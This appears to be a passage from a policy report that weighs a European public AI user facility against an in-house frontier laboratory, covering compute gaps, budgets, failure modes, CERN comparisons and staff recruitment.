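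If developers train a new generation once or twice a year, as Belfield described, a lag of two to three generations is one to three years. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, so the objection assumes that a public laboratory would be further behind than Europe's private ones.

There are decent reasons to expect a new laboratory to lag behind its rivals. It has no earlier model to help build the next one and no customers to reveal its failures, and its staff haven't yet made the mistakes that established teams learned from years ago. Its rivals can also use their models to speed up their own research. According to the blueprint itself, the gap is likely to widen further if those models come to match top experts at that research.

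However, a laboratory that is behind can copy the leaders. Researchers publish some methods, employees change jobs, and an idea is much easier to pursue once somebody has shown that it works. Copying helps most with methods and least with scale, so it can keep the laboratory from falling further behind, provided that its compute grows too.

### How far publicly funded models have got

Several large language models have already been built with public money, and they give a rough idea of how such a laboratory might perform. More than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, released in 2022, over a year, using a French public supercomputer. It came two years after OpenAI's GPT-3, matched it in size and training compute, and generally did worse on English tests.

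The Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of Abu Dhabi funds, employs its own researchers. They trained the language model Falcon 180B on chips rented from Amazon and released it in September 2023. On most tests it scored between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which placed it less than a year behind the frontier. This is only one case, from a very rich government, but an in-house laboratory built the public model that came closest to the frontier.

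Switzerland's Apertus followed in September 2025. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre, using up to 4,096 chips at once. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights, and its training data covers more than 1,000 languages. In the developers' tests, this version roughly equalled the Llama 3.1 model of the same size in general language understanding but was weaker in mathematics and programming. The Llama model was 14 months older, and by late 2026 the larger Apertus was well over two years behind the frontier. Its developers aimed instead to publish everything, including the data and the training code, and to respect the wishes of website owners who opt out of AI training, and they achieved both. A researcher who wants to study how training data shapes a model will find Apertus more useful than a stronger model with secret data.

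OpenEuroLLM, which began in 2025 and is still under way, is more spread out. Some 20 universities, companies and computing centres share a budget of about €37 million and the chip-hours described earlier.

The EU has also tried a competition, in which it in effect acts as a user facility for somebody else's in-house laboratory. According to the European Commission, its Frontier AI Grand Challenge invited developers in February 2026 to propose a model with more than 400 billion parameters (weights). The winner was the EUROPA consortium, which will build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. Heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model* identifies its leader as the Italian company Domyn. A private company had to lead, and the prize is up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing resources for one year, according to Cineca, an Italian supercomputing consortium.

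It is possible to estimate what that prize is worth. If the whole EuroHPC network equals two machines with 24,000 modern chips each, which is a guess, then:

48,000 × 0.025 = 1,200 chips

1,200 × 8,760 × 0.85 ≈ 8.9 million chip-hours

At the earlier rate of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour, this yields about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Belfield gives 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

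The largest of the new plans is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. It has over €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private share at €800 million over five years. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives the compute figure as 100 million chip-hours a year, but it is an AI-written news summary, so the figure deserves some caution.

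| Project | Weights | Training compute (operations) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 176 billion | 4 × 10²³ | One fiftieth |
| Falcon 180B, 2023 | 180 billion | 4 × 10²⁴ | One fifth |
| Apertus, 2025 | 70 billion | 6 × 10²⁴ | One third |
| OpenEuroLLM, under way | A family of models | At most about 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Seven tenths |
| EUROPA, under way | Over 400 billion | About 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Two thirds |
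| EFAI, from 2027 | – | About 1.4 × 10²⁶ a year | Seven times, each year |

The figures for finished models use the earlier rule of thumb for training operations. The figures for the other projects are chip-hours converted at the rate for an H100, which overstates the compute of any project that uses older chips.

Comparing compute alone overstates the lag, because methods improve. By the same rule, DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and got a better model, so EUROPA could be far stronger than GPT-4. But it would still be trained with about a twentieth of the compute that a 100,000-chip gigafactory could use to train one model in 90 days. The target of 400 billion weights does not indicate a frontier model either, since the largest Llama 3.1 model already had 405 billion in 2024.

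The record so far favours the pessimists, since most of these projects either finished one to three years behind the frontier or have the budget of a frontier model from one to three years ago. But the record is weaker evidence than it looks, because no government in this group has yet given a public laboratory the compute of a frontier developer and let it build several models in a row. BLOOM's collaboration lasted a year and EUROPA's prize covers a year, so each supports only one round of development, although much of the benefit comes from the second and third rounds.

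EFAI could be a better test. Its 100 million chip-hours would keep about 13,400 chips busy all year. If it spent a third of those hours on one model, that model would get slightly more compute than Llama 3.1, and the rest would be available for experiments. That is too little to match the leading developers of general-purpose models, and the shortfall will grow if the pool stays the same size. Belfield, citing earlier research, thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was possible by 2030, which is more than 1,000 times EFAI's annual supply.

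Its founders seem to have drawn the same conclusion as the blueprint and chosen a few areas to focus on. Le Fil IA reports that the laboratory will study new architectures, including models of the physical world. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists world models, reinforcement learning and AI agents among its early priorities. A world model learns to predict how a scene will change, which could help control a robot. A laboratory of this size could plausibly lead in world models, but the richest companies already spend heavily on the other two priorities.

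### How such a laboratory goes wrong

Political compromise can spread a laboratory over too many sites, because every member state that pays would like one and a deal that gives each of them one is easy to sign. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, shows the risk of dividing the work among members. Its members supply many of the parts from their own industries, and in 2022 the project disclosed that sections of the reactor vessel did not fit together precisely enough to weld. Repairs contributed to a delay of years. In an AI laboratory, the mismatched parts would be datasets and training software, and nobody would notice the mismatch until a large training run went badly.

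A funder can detect this by comparing the total number of chips the laboratory reports with the largest number that can work on a single job. It can also ask how many site directors have to agree before staff change the data mix. CFG recommends moving away from decisions by consensus, and the blueprint proposes that member states oversee the laboratory while its appointed leaders run it.

Slow procurement can harm a laboratory before its research starts. For example, the blueprint expected five gigafactories by 2027, but the EU opened bidding only on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed. The last bids are due in February 2027, so few of the sites' chips are likely to be running that year. CFG expected a European frontier laboratory to launch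 in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project under a new name, as seems likely, it launched at least eight months late.

In late November 2026 an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). EFAI will have used roughly a third of that time before it opens. The useful measurements are the months between the decision to buy chips and the first full-size job, and the age of the chips when that job starts. Renting chips is faster, as Falcon's developers found. The blueprint accepts renting as a way to begin but warns that a foreign owner could cut off access or tamper with the work.

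Public funders want to know what they are buying, so they tend to specify the model in the contract. The Grand Challenge fixed a minimum size and a set of languages before anyone had run an experiment. EuroHPC JU (2026) left some room by asking for capacity "equivalent to" 400 billion parameters and suggesting a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each prediction. But if the team finds in month four that a much smaller model with more reinforcement learning works better, it will have to choose between building that model and meeting the terms of the contract.

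A laboratory stuck with a fixed plan can look healthy on paper because it meets its milestones. Funders can learn more by asking which projects its leaders have cancelled in the past year and where the chips went. If the leaders have cancelled nothing, they have either been very lucky or aren't choosing between projects. Outside tests also help, because a laboratory's models can improve every quarter and still fall further behind those of other developers. Belfield's plan for a joint project of the United States and its allies would begin with a pilot and increase investment gradually based on the results, so funders could change course before most of the money is spent.

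The laboratory can also lose compute by lending it out, even when each request is reasonable. A university needs 40 chips, a ministry needs 200, and a member state points out that it paid for the machine. EFAI's supply comes to about 274,000 chip-hours a day, so a run as large as Llama 3.1's, at 31 million chip-hours, would take 113 days on the whole pool. It would take 226 days if the laboratory had lent out half the chips, and about 19 months if it had lent out four fifths. Hundreds of small unused allocations can't make up the difference, because chips in a large run have to exchange results constantly over very fast links. The laboratory should track the share of chips that its head of research can reassign within a week. Once that share is small, the institution has become a user facility in practice.

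## What each model costs

A user facility and an in-house laboratory buy the same kinds of chips from the same few suppliers, so their budgets cover most of the same items. The two institutions differ in how many chips they need, how soon they must replace them and who decides when the budget is big enough.

### Drawing up a budget

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has priced a European laboratory in some detail. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. They started from the hardware they thought a newcomer would need to compete by 2026, which was 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" on at most five campuses. Each superchip contains two AI chips. Most of the other costs follow from that number:

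- Chips: €13 billion, at about €65,000 per superchip.
- Network links between the chips: €5 billion.
- Buildings, cooling and power equipment: €6.5 billion, at €14 million for each of 470 megawatts.
- Staff: €4.5 billion, for 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year.
- Electricity: €1.5 billion.
- Maintenance, administration and other running costs: €1 billion.

The total is €31.5 billion, of which chips and network links account for 57 per cent. Some of the figures Juijn and colleagues list do not match their own assumptions. Their electricity price and level of use give a power bill of only about €0.9 billion, and their percentages for network equipment give €5.6 billion, but these differences from the listed figures cancel out.

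The same prices apply to a user facility. The 24,000-chip machine in the earlier example has 6 per cent of the laboratory's hardware, so its hardware, buildings, electricity and maintenance should cost about 6 per cent as much. The table below assumes 300 staff at €100,000 each a year, a third of whom help users. It spreads the cost of buildings over 20 years, and the cost of chips over five years at the facility and three at the laboratory.

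| Yearly cost | User facility, 24,000 chips | In-house laboratory, 400,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing chips and network | €216 million | €6 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €20 million | €325 million |
| Electricity | €30 million | €500 million |
| Maintenance and administration | €20 million | €333 million |
| Staff, including user support | €30 million | €1.5 billion |
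| Model licences | None, with open-weight models | None |
| Total | About €316 million | About €8.7 billion |

The facility's total cost is about €1.80 per chip-hour, which a funder can compare with commercial cloud prices. If 500 projects share the machine, each costs the public about €630,000 a year.

How often the chips are replaced affects the cost more than anything else in the table except the number of chips. A laboratory that kept its chips for five years would save €2.4 billion a year, but by the end its rivals would have far faster chips. A facility can tolerate old chips for longer because many of its users don't need the newest ones. It still has to plan for replacement from the start, because a government that pays for a machine once and then only for its electricity will own an obsolete machine within a decade.

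The table probably leaves out some overheads, judging by CERN's accounts. CERN spent CHF 1,398 million in 2025. Of this, 22 per cent went on running the accelerators, 23 per cent on upgrades, studies of future colliders and other scientific projects, and 42 per cent on infrastructure and services, which includes administration, safety, buildings and energy. A computing centre on a university campus can use many of its host's services, but a new treaty organisation with its own site would have to pay for its own. Strong security would add to both models' budgets, especially the laboratory's.

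### Who decides how large the bill is

CERN's member states decide its size. CERN set their total contributions for 2026 at CHF 1,232 million, up less than 1 per cent from 2025. Germany pays CHF 252 million of this, about a fifth, and Estonia pays about CHF 2 million. When CERN waived Ukraine's contribution as an associate member for 2025, the member states shared the shortfall of about CHF 1 million. When work falls behind schedule, CERN pays for it later, and in 2025 it moved CHF 84 million of spending on materials into future years. These delays annoy physicists, but no rival collider makes the LHC obsolete in the meantime.

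An AI facility can work in much the same way. If its members freeze the budget, its chips get older and its queues get longer, but it can still offer useful computing time. A frontier laboratory with a frozen budget soon falls behind the frontier, because the frontier depends on what its rivals spend.

Abecassis and colleagues tried to project that spending in the Oxford blueprint. They took two starting points from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The first was $480 million for training Grok 4, which includes a share of the hardware's cost and the electricity but no salaries. The second was $3 billion for the hardware of the cluster that trained Grok 3. They then assumed that costs would keep growing at past rates, which were 2.4 times a year for the largest training runs and 1.9 times a year for the leading clusters:

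Training run in 2028: $0.48 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

Cluster in 2028: $3 billion × 1.9³ ≈ $20.6 billion

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

At these rates, the cost of a leading run doubles every nine or ten months. A laboratory that could just afford the leading run of 2025 could pay for about 7 per cent of the leading run of 2028 with the same money.

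Other forecasts vary widely. The blueprint notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times the blueprint's own projection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. Belfield thought the data centre for the largest run possible by 2030 would also take hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Epoch AI, which supplied the blueprint's starting figures, warns that the method behind them has significant limitations.

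The projection for 2026 is hard to check because the leading developers don't publish what their newest runs cost. The closest available figure is OpenAI's total spending. In the third quarter of 2026 the company took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent roughly $21 billion in three months, including the cost of serving its customers. The blueprint's projected run would take about 5 per cent of that, and a run costing $5–10 billion would take between a quarter and a half. OpenAI could afford either, so its total spending doesn't show which forecast is closer.

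The blueprint's figures are for a single run or a single cluster, and a leading company may pay for several in a year. This helps explain why CFG's estimate looks so much higher. Its €18 billion for chips and network links is about three times the blueprint's projection for the leading cluster of 2026, but it covers five clusters at about €3.6 billion each. Juijn and colleagues thought any one of the five could train a model as large as those the leading companies were then developing.

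A laboratory can make its costs less dependent on its rivals' spending by working on something different. Juijn and colleagues recommend funding between three and ten programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, rather than trying to beat American companies with the methods those companies already use. But they don't expect this to be cheaper. Running several programmes at once takes more compute than running one, and whichever approach succeeds will probably still need a great deal of compute to produce a competitive model.

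### What governments have committed

Public commitments are small beside these sums. *A CERN for AI-assisted science* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) reports that the EU has offered up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven AI Gigafactories and expects this to attract at least €20 billion more. The paper also reports that Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to sovereign compute, meaning computing power under its own control, with up to half going to public supercomputers.

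| Budget | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's sovereign compute | C$2 billion | Five years |
| CERN's total spending | CHF 1.4 billion | One year, 2025 |
| Public money for the EU's gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | One-off, for up to seven sites |
| CFG's proposed laboratory | €31.5 billion | Three years |
| OpenAI's revenue | $10 billion | Three months, 2026 |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss | $10.9 billion | Three months, 2026 |

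OpenAI spends the equivalent of CERN's annual budget about every eight days (at roughly $1.25 to the Swiss franc), and the equivalent of Canada's five-year commitment in about a week. The comparison is a little unfair, since a public laboratory would not have to serve OpenAI's customers. But it would also lack the revenue from them, and would have to ask its members for the difference.

If the EU gets all seven gigafactories for €30 billion, each will cost about €4.3 billion. That is less than the blueprint's projection for the leading cluster of 2026. The sites will open in 2027 at the earliest, and the projection for that year is $10.8 billion. With 100,000 processors per site, the cost is about €43,000 per processor including the building, compared with €61,000 in CFG's estimate. CFG's prices may be somewhat high, or the bidders may plan to use cheaper chips.

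CFG's laboratory would also be hard to fund. It needs €10.5 billion a year, about three quarters of what the EU spends annually on Horizon Europe, its main research programme. Juijn and colleagues consider it unrealistic to take this much from the existing EU budget, and they doubt that new EU revenue sources would arrive in time. Instead, they say, the member states could borrow jointly, as they did on a much larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, or the European Commission, governments and companies could pool their money. Joint borrowing requires a repayment plan, so the laboratory would have to earn an income. EFAI's initial funding is about a thirtieth of CFG's estimate.

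### When a facility is the expensive option

The facility in the first table is cheap because it lends a fixed number of chips and runs models that cost nothing to license. A facility that gives its users commercial frontier models is a different matter. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If a facility offered as much to 12,000 users on 220 working days a year, it would pay:

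12,000 × 220 × $2,400 ≈ $6.3 billion a year

With 12,639 users, the number CERN counted at the end of 2025, the bill rises to $6.7 billion. That is nearly four times what CERN spent that year and about two thirds of the yearly cost of the 400,000-chip laboratory, but it wouldn't leave the facility with a model of its own.

The daily figure is very unstable. By the investor Tunguz's reading of OpenAI's earlier data, the median rose from $14 a day in late March 2026 to more than $600 by mid-August. Fortune (2026) also reported the August figure. In August, one researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day, and by November the top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026).

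| Daily use per person | Who used this much at OpenAI in 2026 | Yearly bill for 12,639 users |
|---|---|---|
| $14 | Median researcher, late March | $39 million |
| $600 | Median researcher, mid-August | $1.7 billion |
| $2,400 | Median researcher, November report | $6.7 billion |
| $7,000 | Top tenth of researchers, mid-August | $19.5 billion |
| $23,000 | Top researchers, November report | $64 billion |

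As a forecast, $6.7 billion is too high. OpenAI's staff develop AI for a living and are encouraged to use it, whereas a physicist who mostly builds detectors would use much less. CERN's headcount also overstates how many users are active on a given day. If only a fifth were active, the bill would fall to $1.3 billion. A large public customer should also be able to negotiate a discount on list prices.

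Prices are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices fell more than tenfold over about two years, which could be as little as 3.3-fold a year, with large differences between tasks. At Gundlach and colleagues' rates, work that costs $2,400 today would cost $240 to $480 a year from now, and the bill for all 12,639 users would drop to between $0.7 billion and $1.3 billion.

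But falling prices only save money for people who keep doing the same work at the same level of quality. Daily use by OpenAI's median researcher rose from $14 to $2,400 in about eight months, so growth in use far outweighed any fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues also note that much of the progress on difficult tests has come from more expensive models. Users who can stay with one model will therefore cost less every year, while those who always need the newest one may not.

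Using the median also understates the bill, because a few very heavy users raise the average. In August the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers used at least $7,000 each and the next 40% at least $600, so the average was at least $940 even if everyone else used nothing. A facility that paid for whatever its users wanted would have to budget for the average.

It would be wiser to set a limit. Split equally among 12,639 users, the €316 million that runs the 24,000-chip machine would buy each of them about €114 of AI a day, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI's median researcher uses. Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician who wants public frontier AI for academic research, has a better proposal than equal shares. All researchers would have free basic access, and those who needed large amounts of compute or teams of AI agents would apply for them. If basic access cost $20 a day per researcher and 1,500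 people on selected projects received another $2,400 a day each, the total would be about $850 million, or about half of CERN's budget. The members could change that total by approving more or fewer projects.

Training a model in-house would not remove this cost, because running costs grow with use. A laboratory that served the same 12,639 people would avoid paying the commercial developer's profit margin, if there is one, but would still need chips to answer all their requests.

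### Income from licences and rented capacity

CERN earns very little from its inventions. Of its CHF 1,438 million revenue in 2025, almost nine tenths came from contributions by member and associate member states. Only CHF 4 million, or 0.3 per cent, came from knowledge transfer, the heading that covers income from its technology. That share is surely small partly because CERN has to publish its results, so an AI facility with the same rule should not count on licence income.

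A facility can charge companies for private use of its machines, as the American facilities do. If it charges only the full cost, the fees leave nothing to subsidise other users. If it sold a fifth of the 24,000-chip machine's chip-hours at €1.80 each, it would recover about €63 million, a fifth of its budget, and public users would lose a fifth of their compute. Charging more than cost would help the budget, but it would give the facility a reason to favour paying customers, and commercial cloud providers would complain about a subsidised competitor.

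An in-house laboratory has more to sell than a user facility, because it can charge for access to its models or license them to companies that build products on them. The blueprint suggests that all members could share the licensing rights, or that each could receive rights in proportion to its contribution. It says most of the valuable knowledge will probably be trade secrets, since leading developers avoid the disclosure that a patent requires. A laboratory that wants licence income therefore has to keep some of its work confidential, even when there is no safety reason to.

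OpenAI's revenue covered a little under half of its adjusted costs in the third quarter of 2026, according to its accounts. If the 400,000-chip laboratory did equally well, which is optimistic for a newcomer with no customers, it would earn about €4.1 billion a year and its members would pay the other €4.5 billion. The members may also want the model cheaply themselves, and the blueprint includes "guaranteed, cheap access" for their companies, but any discount would make it harder to repay a loan.

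Being behind the leaders would hurt income even more. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a laboratory that is a year behind has to sell its model for a tenth to a fifth of what the leaders charged when they reached the same level. It might still charge more to governments and hospitals that want a supplier subject to their own laws. But a repayment plan that assumes frontier prices for a model one to three years behind the frontier will fail.

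### What is left if the project stops

Juijn and colleagues argue that governments could recover most of the infrastructure investment in a failed project by renting the clusters to companies and academics. How much they recover depends heavily on when they stop. They would not recover salaries, electricity and other running costs, which total €7 billion over three years. The table below assumes that the laboratory buys all its hardware at the start, that buildings lose 5% of their value each year, and that chips and network links lose theirs evenly over either five or three years.

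| Project stops after | Spent so far | Value left if chips last five years | Value left if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | €26.8 billion | €20.6 billion | €18.2 billion |
| Three years | €31.5 billion | €12.7 billion | €5.5 billion |

Governments that stop after a year might recover two thirds or more of their money, but those that stop after three years could recover less than a fifth. This favours holding an early, serious review with the power to close the laboratory, and buying chips in stages so that governments can cancel later orders.

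The value of the chips also depends on why the project failed. If its researchers fell behind better ones, other developers would probably be glad to rent the hardware. If AI stopped improving or customers lost interest, every cluster owner would be trying to rent out chips at once. The blueprint treats this second case as less of a problem, on the grounds that the infrastructure would serve other national priorities. Some of it would, but public researchers who need chips can rarely pay enough to recover billions of euros.

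CFG and the blueprint also disagree about smaller projects. Juijn and colleagues call large-scale investment "the conservative option" because they expect most customers to choose the best model and a cheap, inferior one to earn almost nothing. They illustrate this with a curve of investment against value that uses made-up numbers. The blueprint calls the investment "not all-or-nothing" because even a failed attempt would leave something useful behind. CFG's argument is stronger if the laboratory has to repay a loan from sales, while the blueprint's is stronger if members would be content with better public services and more domestic expertise.

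CERN provides some evidence that a public laboratory can have economic benefits that do not appear in its accounts. AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN's socio-economic contributions as a global research hub* reports 111 investment deals by 27 start-ups and spin-offs between 2008 and 2025, each worth between CHF 10,000 and CHF 2.4 billion. In a survey of former CERN staff and users, 95 per cent of the 982 respondents said their time there had helped their careers. However, people with good memories of CERN were probably more likely to respond, and the CHF 2.4 billion deal could outweigh most of the others. The gains also went to the companies and the alumni, so they would not help a government repay a loan.

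## Where the researchers come from

Many of the people who take knowledge home from CERN are visitors it never employed. An in-house laboratory cannot rely on visitors in this way, and often has to compete for staff with companies that pay several times as much.

### Researchers on another institution's payroll

Before CERN registers a visiting researcher, the researcher's institution has to sign CERN's *Home Institution Declaration (HID)* (2024). By signing, the institution certifies that the visitor has a job, a student place, a grant or a pension, and enough money to live in the Geneva area, and it takes responsibility for the visitor's health and accident insurance. CERN pays some visitors a subsistence allowance, but only to cover extra living costs, never as payment for work, according to CERN's *Experiment Associates (EXAS)*.

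The arrangement favours institutions that can afford to send people, because free beam time is worth little to a university with no travel budget.

CAIRNE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, has identified six keys to CERN's success. CAIRNE's chair and deputy chair, Hoos and Irgens, describe four that concern the institution: a founding treaty, independence from industry and from any single government, a council with a scientific and a political delegate from each country, and stable long-term funding. The other two concern people. CERN is concentrated in one place, so talent, money and equipment reach the critical mass that hard technical problems require. Scientists also come from all over Europe for a time, then take what they have learned back to their universities and companies.

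This list is based on a single success. ITER also has a treaty, public money and one main site, but it is years late, so those attributes are not enough by themselves.

Whether researchers gather at a facility and carry much back home also depends on the machine. Physicists go to Geneva because the detectors are there, but users of an AI facility can log in from home. They would neither gather nor carry much back unless the facility created visiting places. These places need not be expensive. CERN (2026) puts the average cost of an associate at €5,300 to €9,200 a month, depending on the type. At those rates, 200 places would cost €13–22 million a year, or 4 to 7 per cent of the 24,000-chip facility's budget, if home institutions kept paying the salaries.

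The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* also cites CERN, but to support a central hub with in-house AI teams. It credits CERN's concentrated structure with attracting 70 per cent of the world's leading particle physicists. Most physicists who work at CERN are visiting users, however, so the figure is better evidence for a user facility than for an in-house laboratory.

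### Pay and contracts

CERN's own staff are the closest public comparison for an in-house laboratory. Everyone joins on a time-limited contract, according to CERN's *Contract Types*. Staff can stay for up to eight years and, depending on their job, may apply for an indefinite contract, which is not guaranteed. Research fellows usually get two years, with a possible third. CERN encourages both staff and fellows to take their expertise back to their own countries.

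Fixed terms might suit a frontier laboratory too, but some of CERN's other rules would not. CERN's *Indefinite Contract* describes a yearly round, with vacancies in summer and review boards in autumn. An engineer with an offer from OpenAI may not wait that long. A 2026 vacancy, CERN's *HR Data Analyst*, was open only to nationals of member and associate member states. An AI laboratory with the same rule could not hire American or Chinese researchers unless their countries joined.

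CERN's pay is decent by academic standards. A research fellow with a doctorate gets CHF 6,911 to 7,326 a month after tax, and CERN's *Pay, Benefits, and Support* lists minimum pay for new staff of up to CHF 10,845. Each year, CERN adjusts basic pay in line with living costs in Geneva and civil servants' pay in Switzerland and the larger member states. The provisional rise for 2026 was 1 per cent.

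AI companies hire in a different market. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker a month (Kabir 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Stock for its 5,300 employees made up $1.1 billion of the total, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光*). OpenAI's UK arm spent an average of £2.3 million on each of its 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The London average was £1.1 million a year earlier, according to IT之家 (2026, *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星*), which adds that researchers earn the most and that the office also includes sales and policy staff.

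The table compares what each employer spends per person, including benefits, at $1.17 to the euro and $1.32 to the pound.

| Person | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|
| CERN doctoral student | $5,300 |
| CERN research fellow | $11,900 |
| CERN staff member, grade 6 | $21,200 |
| CERN staff member, grade 10, the highest listed | $42,500 |
| Anthropic employee, without stock | $38,000 |
| Anthropic employee, with stock | $107,000 |
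| OpenAI UK employee, with stock | $258,000 |

Stock accounts for most of the pay gap between AI companies and public laboratories. Without it, Anthropic's average pay is below what CERN spends per person on its most senior staff. A public laboratory could therefore match the companies' cash pay for many people, but it has no shares to give them.

CFG's budget of €500,000 (about $585,000) per person a year would cover Anthropic's average pay without stock ($453,000) but not with it ($1.28 million). Matching the average with stock for 3,000 people would cost about €3.3 billion a year instead of €1.5 billion. Member states would also have to defend paying an engineer more than their prime ministers.

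The Centre for Future Generations wants RAISE to be legally independent of the European Commission, partly so that it can pay competitive wages. It also argues that access to computing, autonomy and the chance to work on large projects helped the UK AI Security Institute recruit from industry. Some researchers clearly accept lower pay in exchange for other benefits, but nobody knows how many would do so for a new institution without a reputation.

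### Who would come home

In the Oxford blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in countries other than the United States and China. They conclude that a group of bridge powers might "call home" a large proportion of the leading researchers if it offered substantial salaries and an inspiring project.

The number comes from public biographies of the 100 most-cited people with the tag "machine learning" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, as of 25 October 2025. A researcher had to meet only one of the two conditions, so a Canadian who has spent 30 years in California counts, and so does an American in London. The 13 who don't count are Americans and Chinese who work in the United States or China.

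The figure shows that AI research is very international, but it is little help in estimating recruitment. It doesn't separate people who already live in a bridge power from people who would have to move there. It also includes every country except two, so a researcher from Russia counts as much as one from France. Even a researcher who lives in a bridge power may already work for an American company, as OpenAI's London staff do.

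Citation counts are a poor guide to whom a laboratory should hire. They accumulate over a career, which favours people whose best-known papers are ten or twenty years old. Researchers also choose their own tags on Google Scholar, so somebody who uses "deep learning" may not appear in a list based on a different tag. The engineers who run the largest training jobs often publish little, and the papers they do publish may have hundreds of authors.

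A researcher's birthplace is not enough to predict whether they would move, because the decision also depends on a partner's job, the children's schools, the number of chips at the laboratory and who else has signed up. The laboratory's founders could find out more by showing a draft contract, with a salary, a site and a compute budget, to 50 people who have led large training runs.

According to the blueprint, unease about the leading companies should help the institution recruit researchers. *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, gives a little evidence for this. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI companies were racing to build something they might be unable to control. But people who leave one AI company often go to another. The same report describes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, leaving with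 three senior colleagues to found a start-up, and two OpenAI researchers leaving for Google and Meta.

### Skills that are easy and hard to hire

A user facility needs engineers who keep the machines running and help outside researchers use them. A support engineer might work out why a biologist's program uses only one of the eight chips reserved for it, or how to move a project from an old machine to a new one. Supercomputing centres already train people for this work, and a facility can probably hire them at roughly CERN's pay rates. It also needs reviewers, who work only a few days a year and keep their other jobs.

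An in-house laboratory needs some of the same engineers, along with people who have led a very large training run. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* explains why such leaders are scarce. Teams learn a good training recipe through expensive trial and error, and much of it is never written down. Only a few companies have enough chips to give anyone the experience. One recruiter estimated that 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the long first stage of training on general data. That figure is a guess, and recruiters profit from scarcity, but a ByteDance recruiter's 2024 list of targets also had only a few hundred names.

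Companies pay these people so much because compute is expensive. The 400,000-chip laboratory spends €6 billion a year replacing chips and network equipment. A better recipe that saved 5 per cent of that would be worth €300 million, enough to pay 600 people at CFG's average.

Researchers take their knowledge with them, so a new laboratory could gain a lot from a handful of appointments and lose as much when those people leave. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year, and roughly 30 of them joined its rival Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). By CAIRNE's standard, a public laboratory has done part of its job if its engineers leave for companies in its member states, but has only trained people for its competitors if they leave for companies in San Francisco.

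Researchers below the very top may be getting easier to hire. Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruitment at ByteDance and Meituan, says the Chinese job market turned in employers' favour in 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026). Some graduates with papers at leading conferences and internships at top laboratories could not get an interview. ChinaTechNews reports that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training. In such a market, a public laboratory could find good junior researchers if its security rules allowed it to hire them, but it would still need someone experienced to lead them.

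### What Meta's money bought

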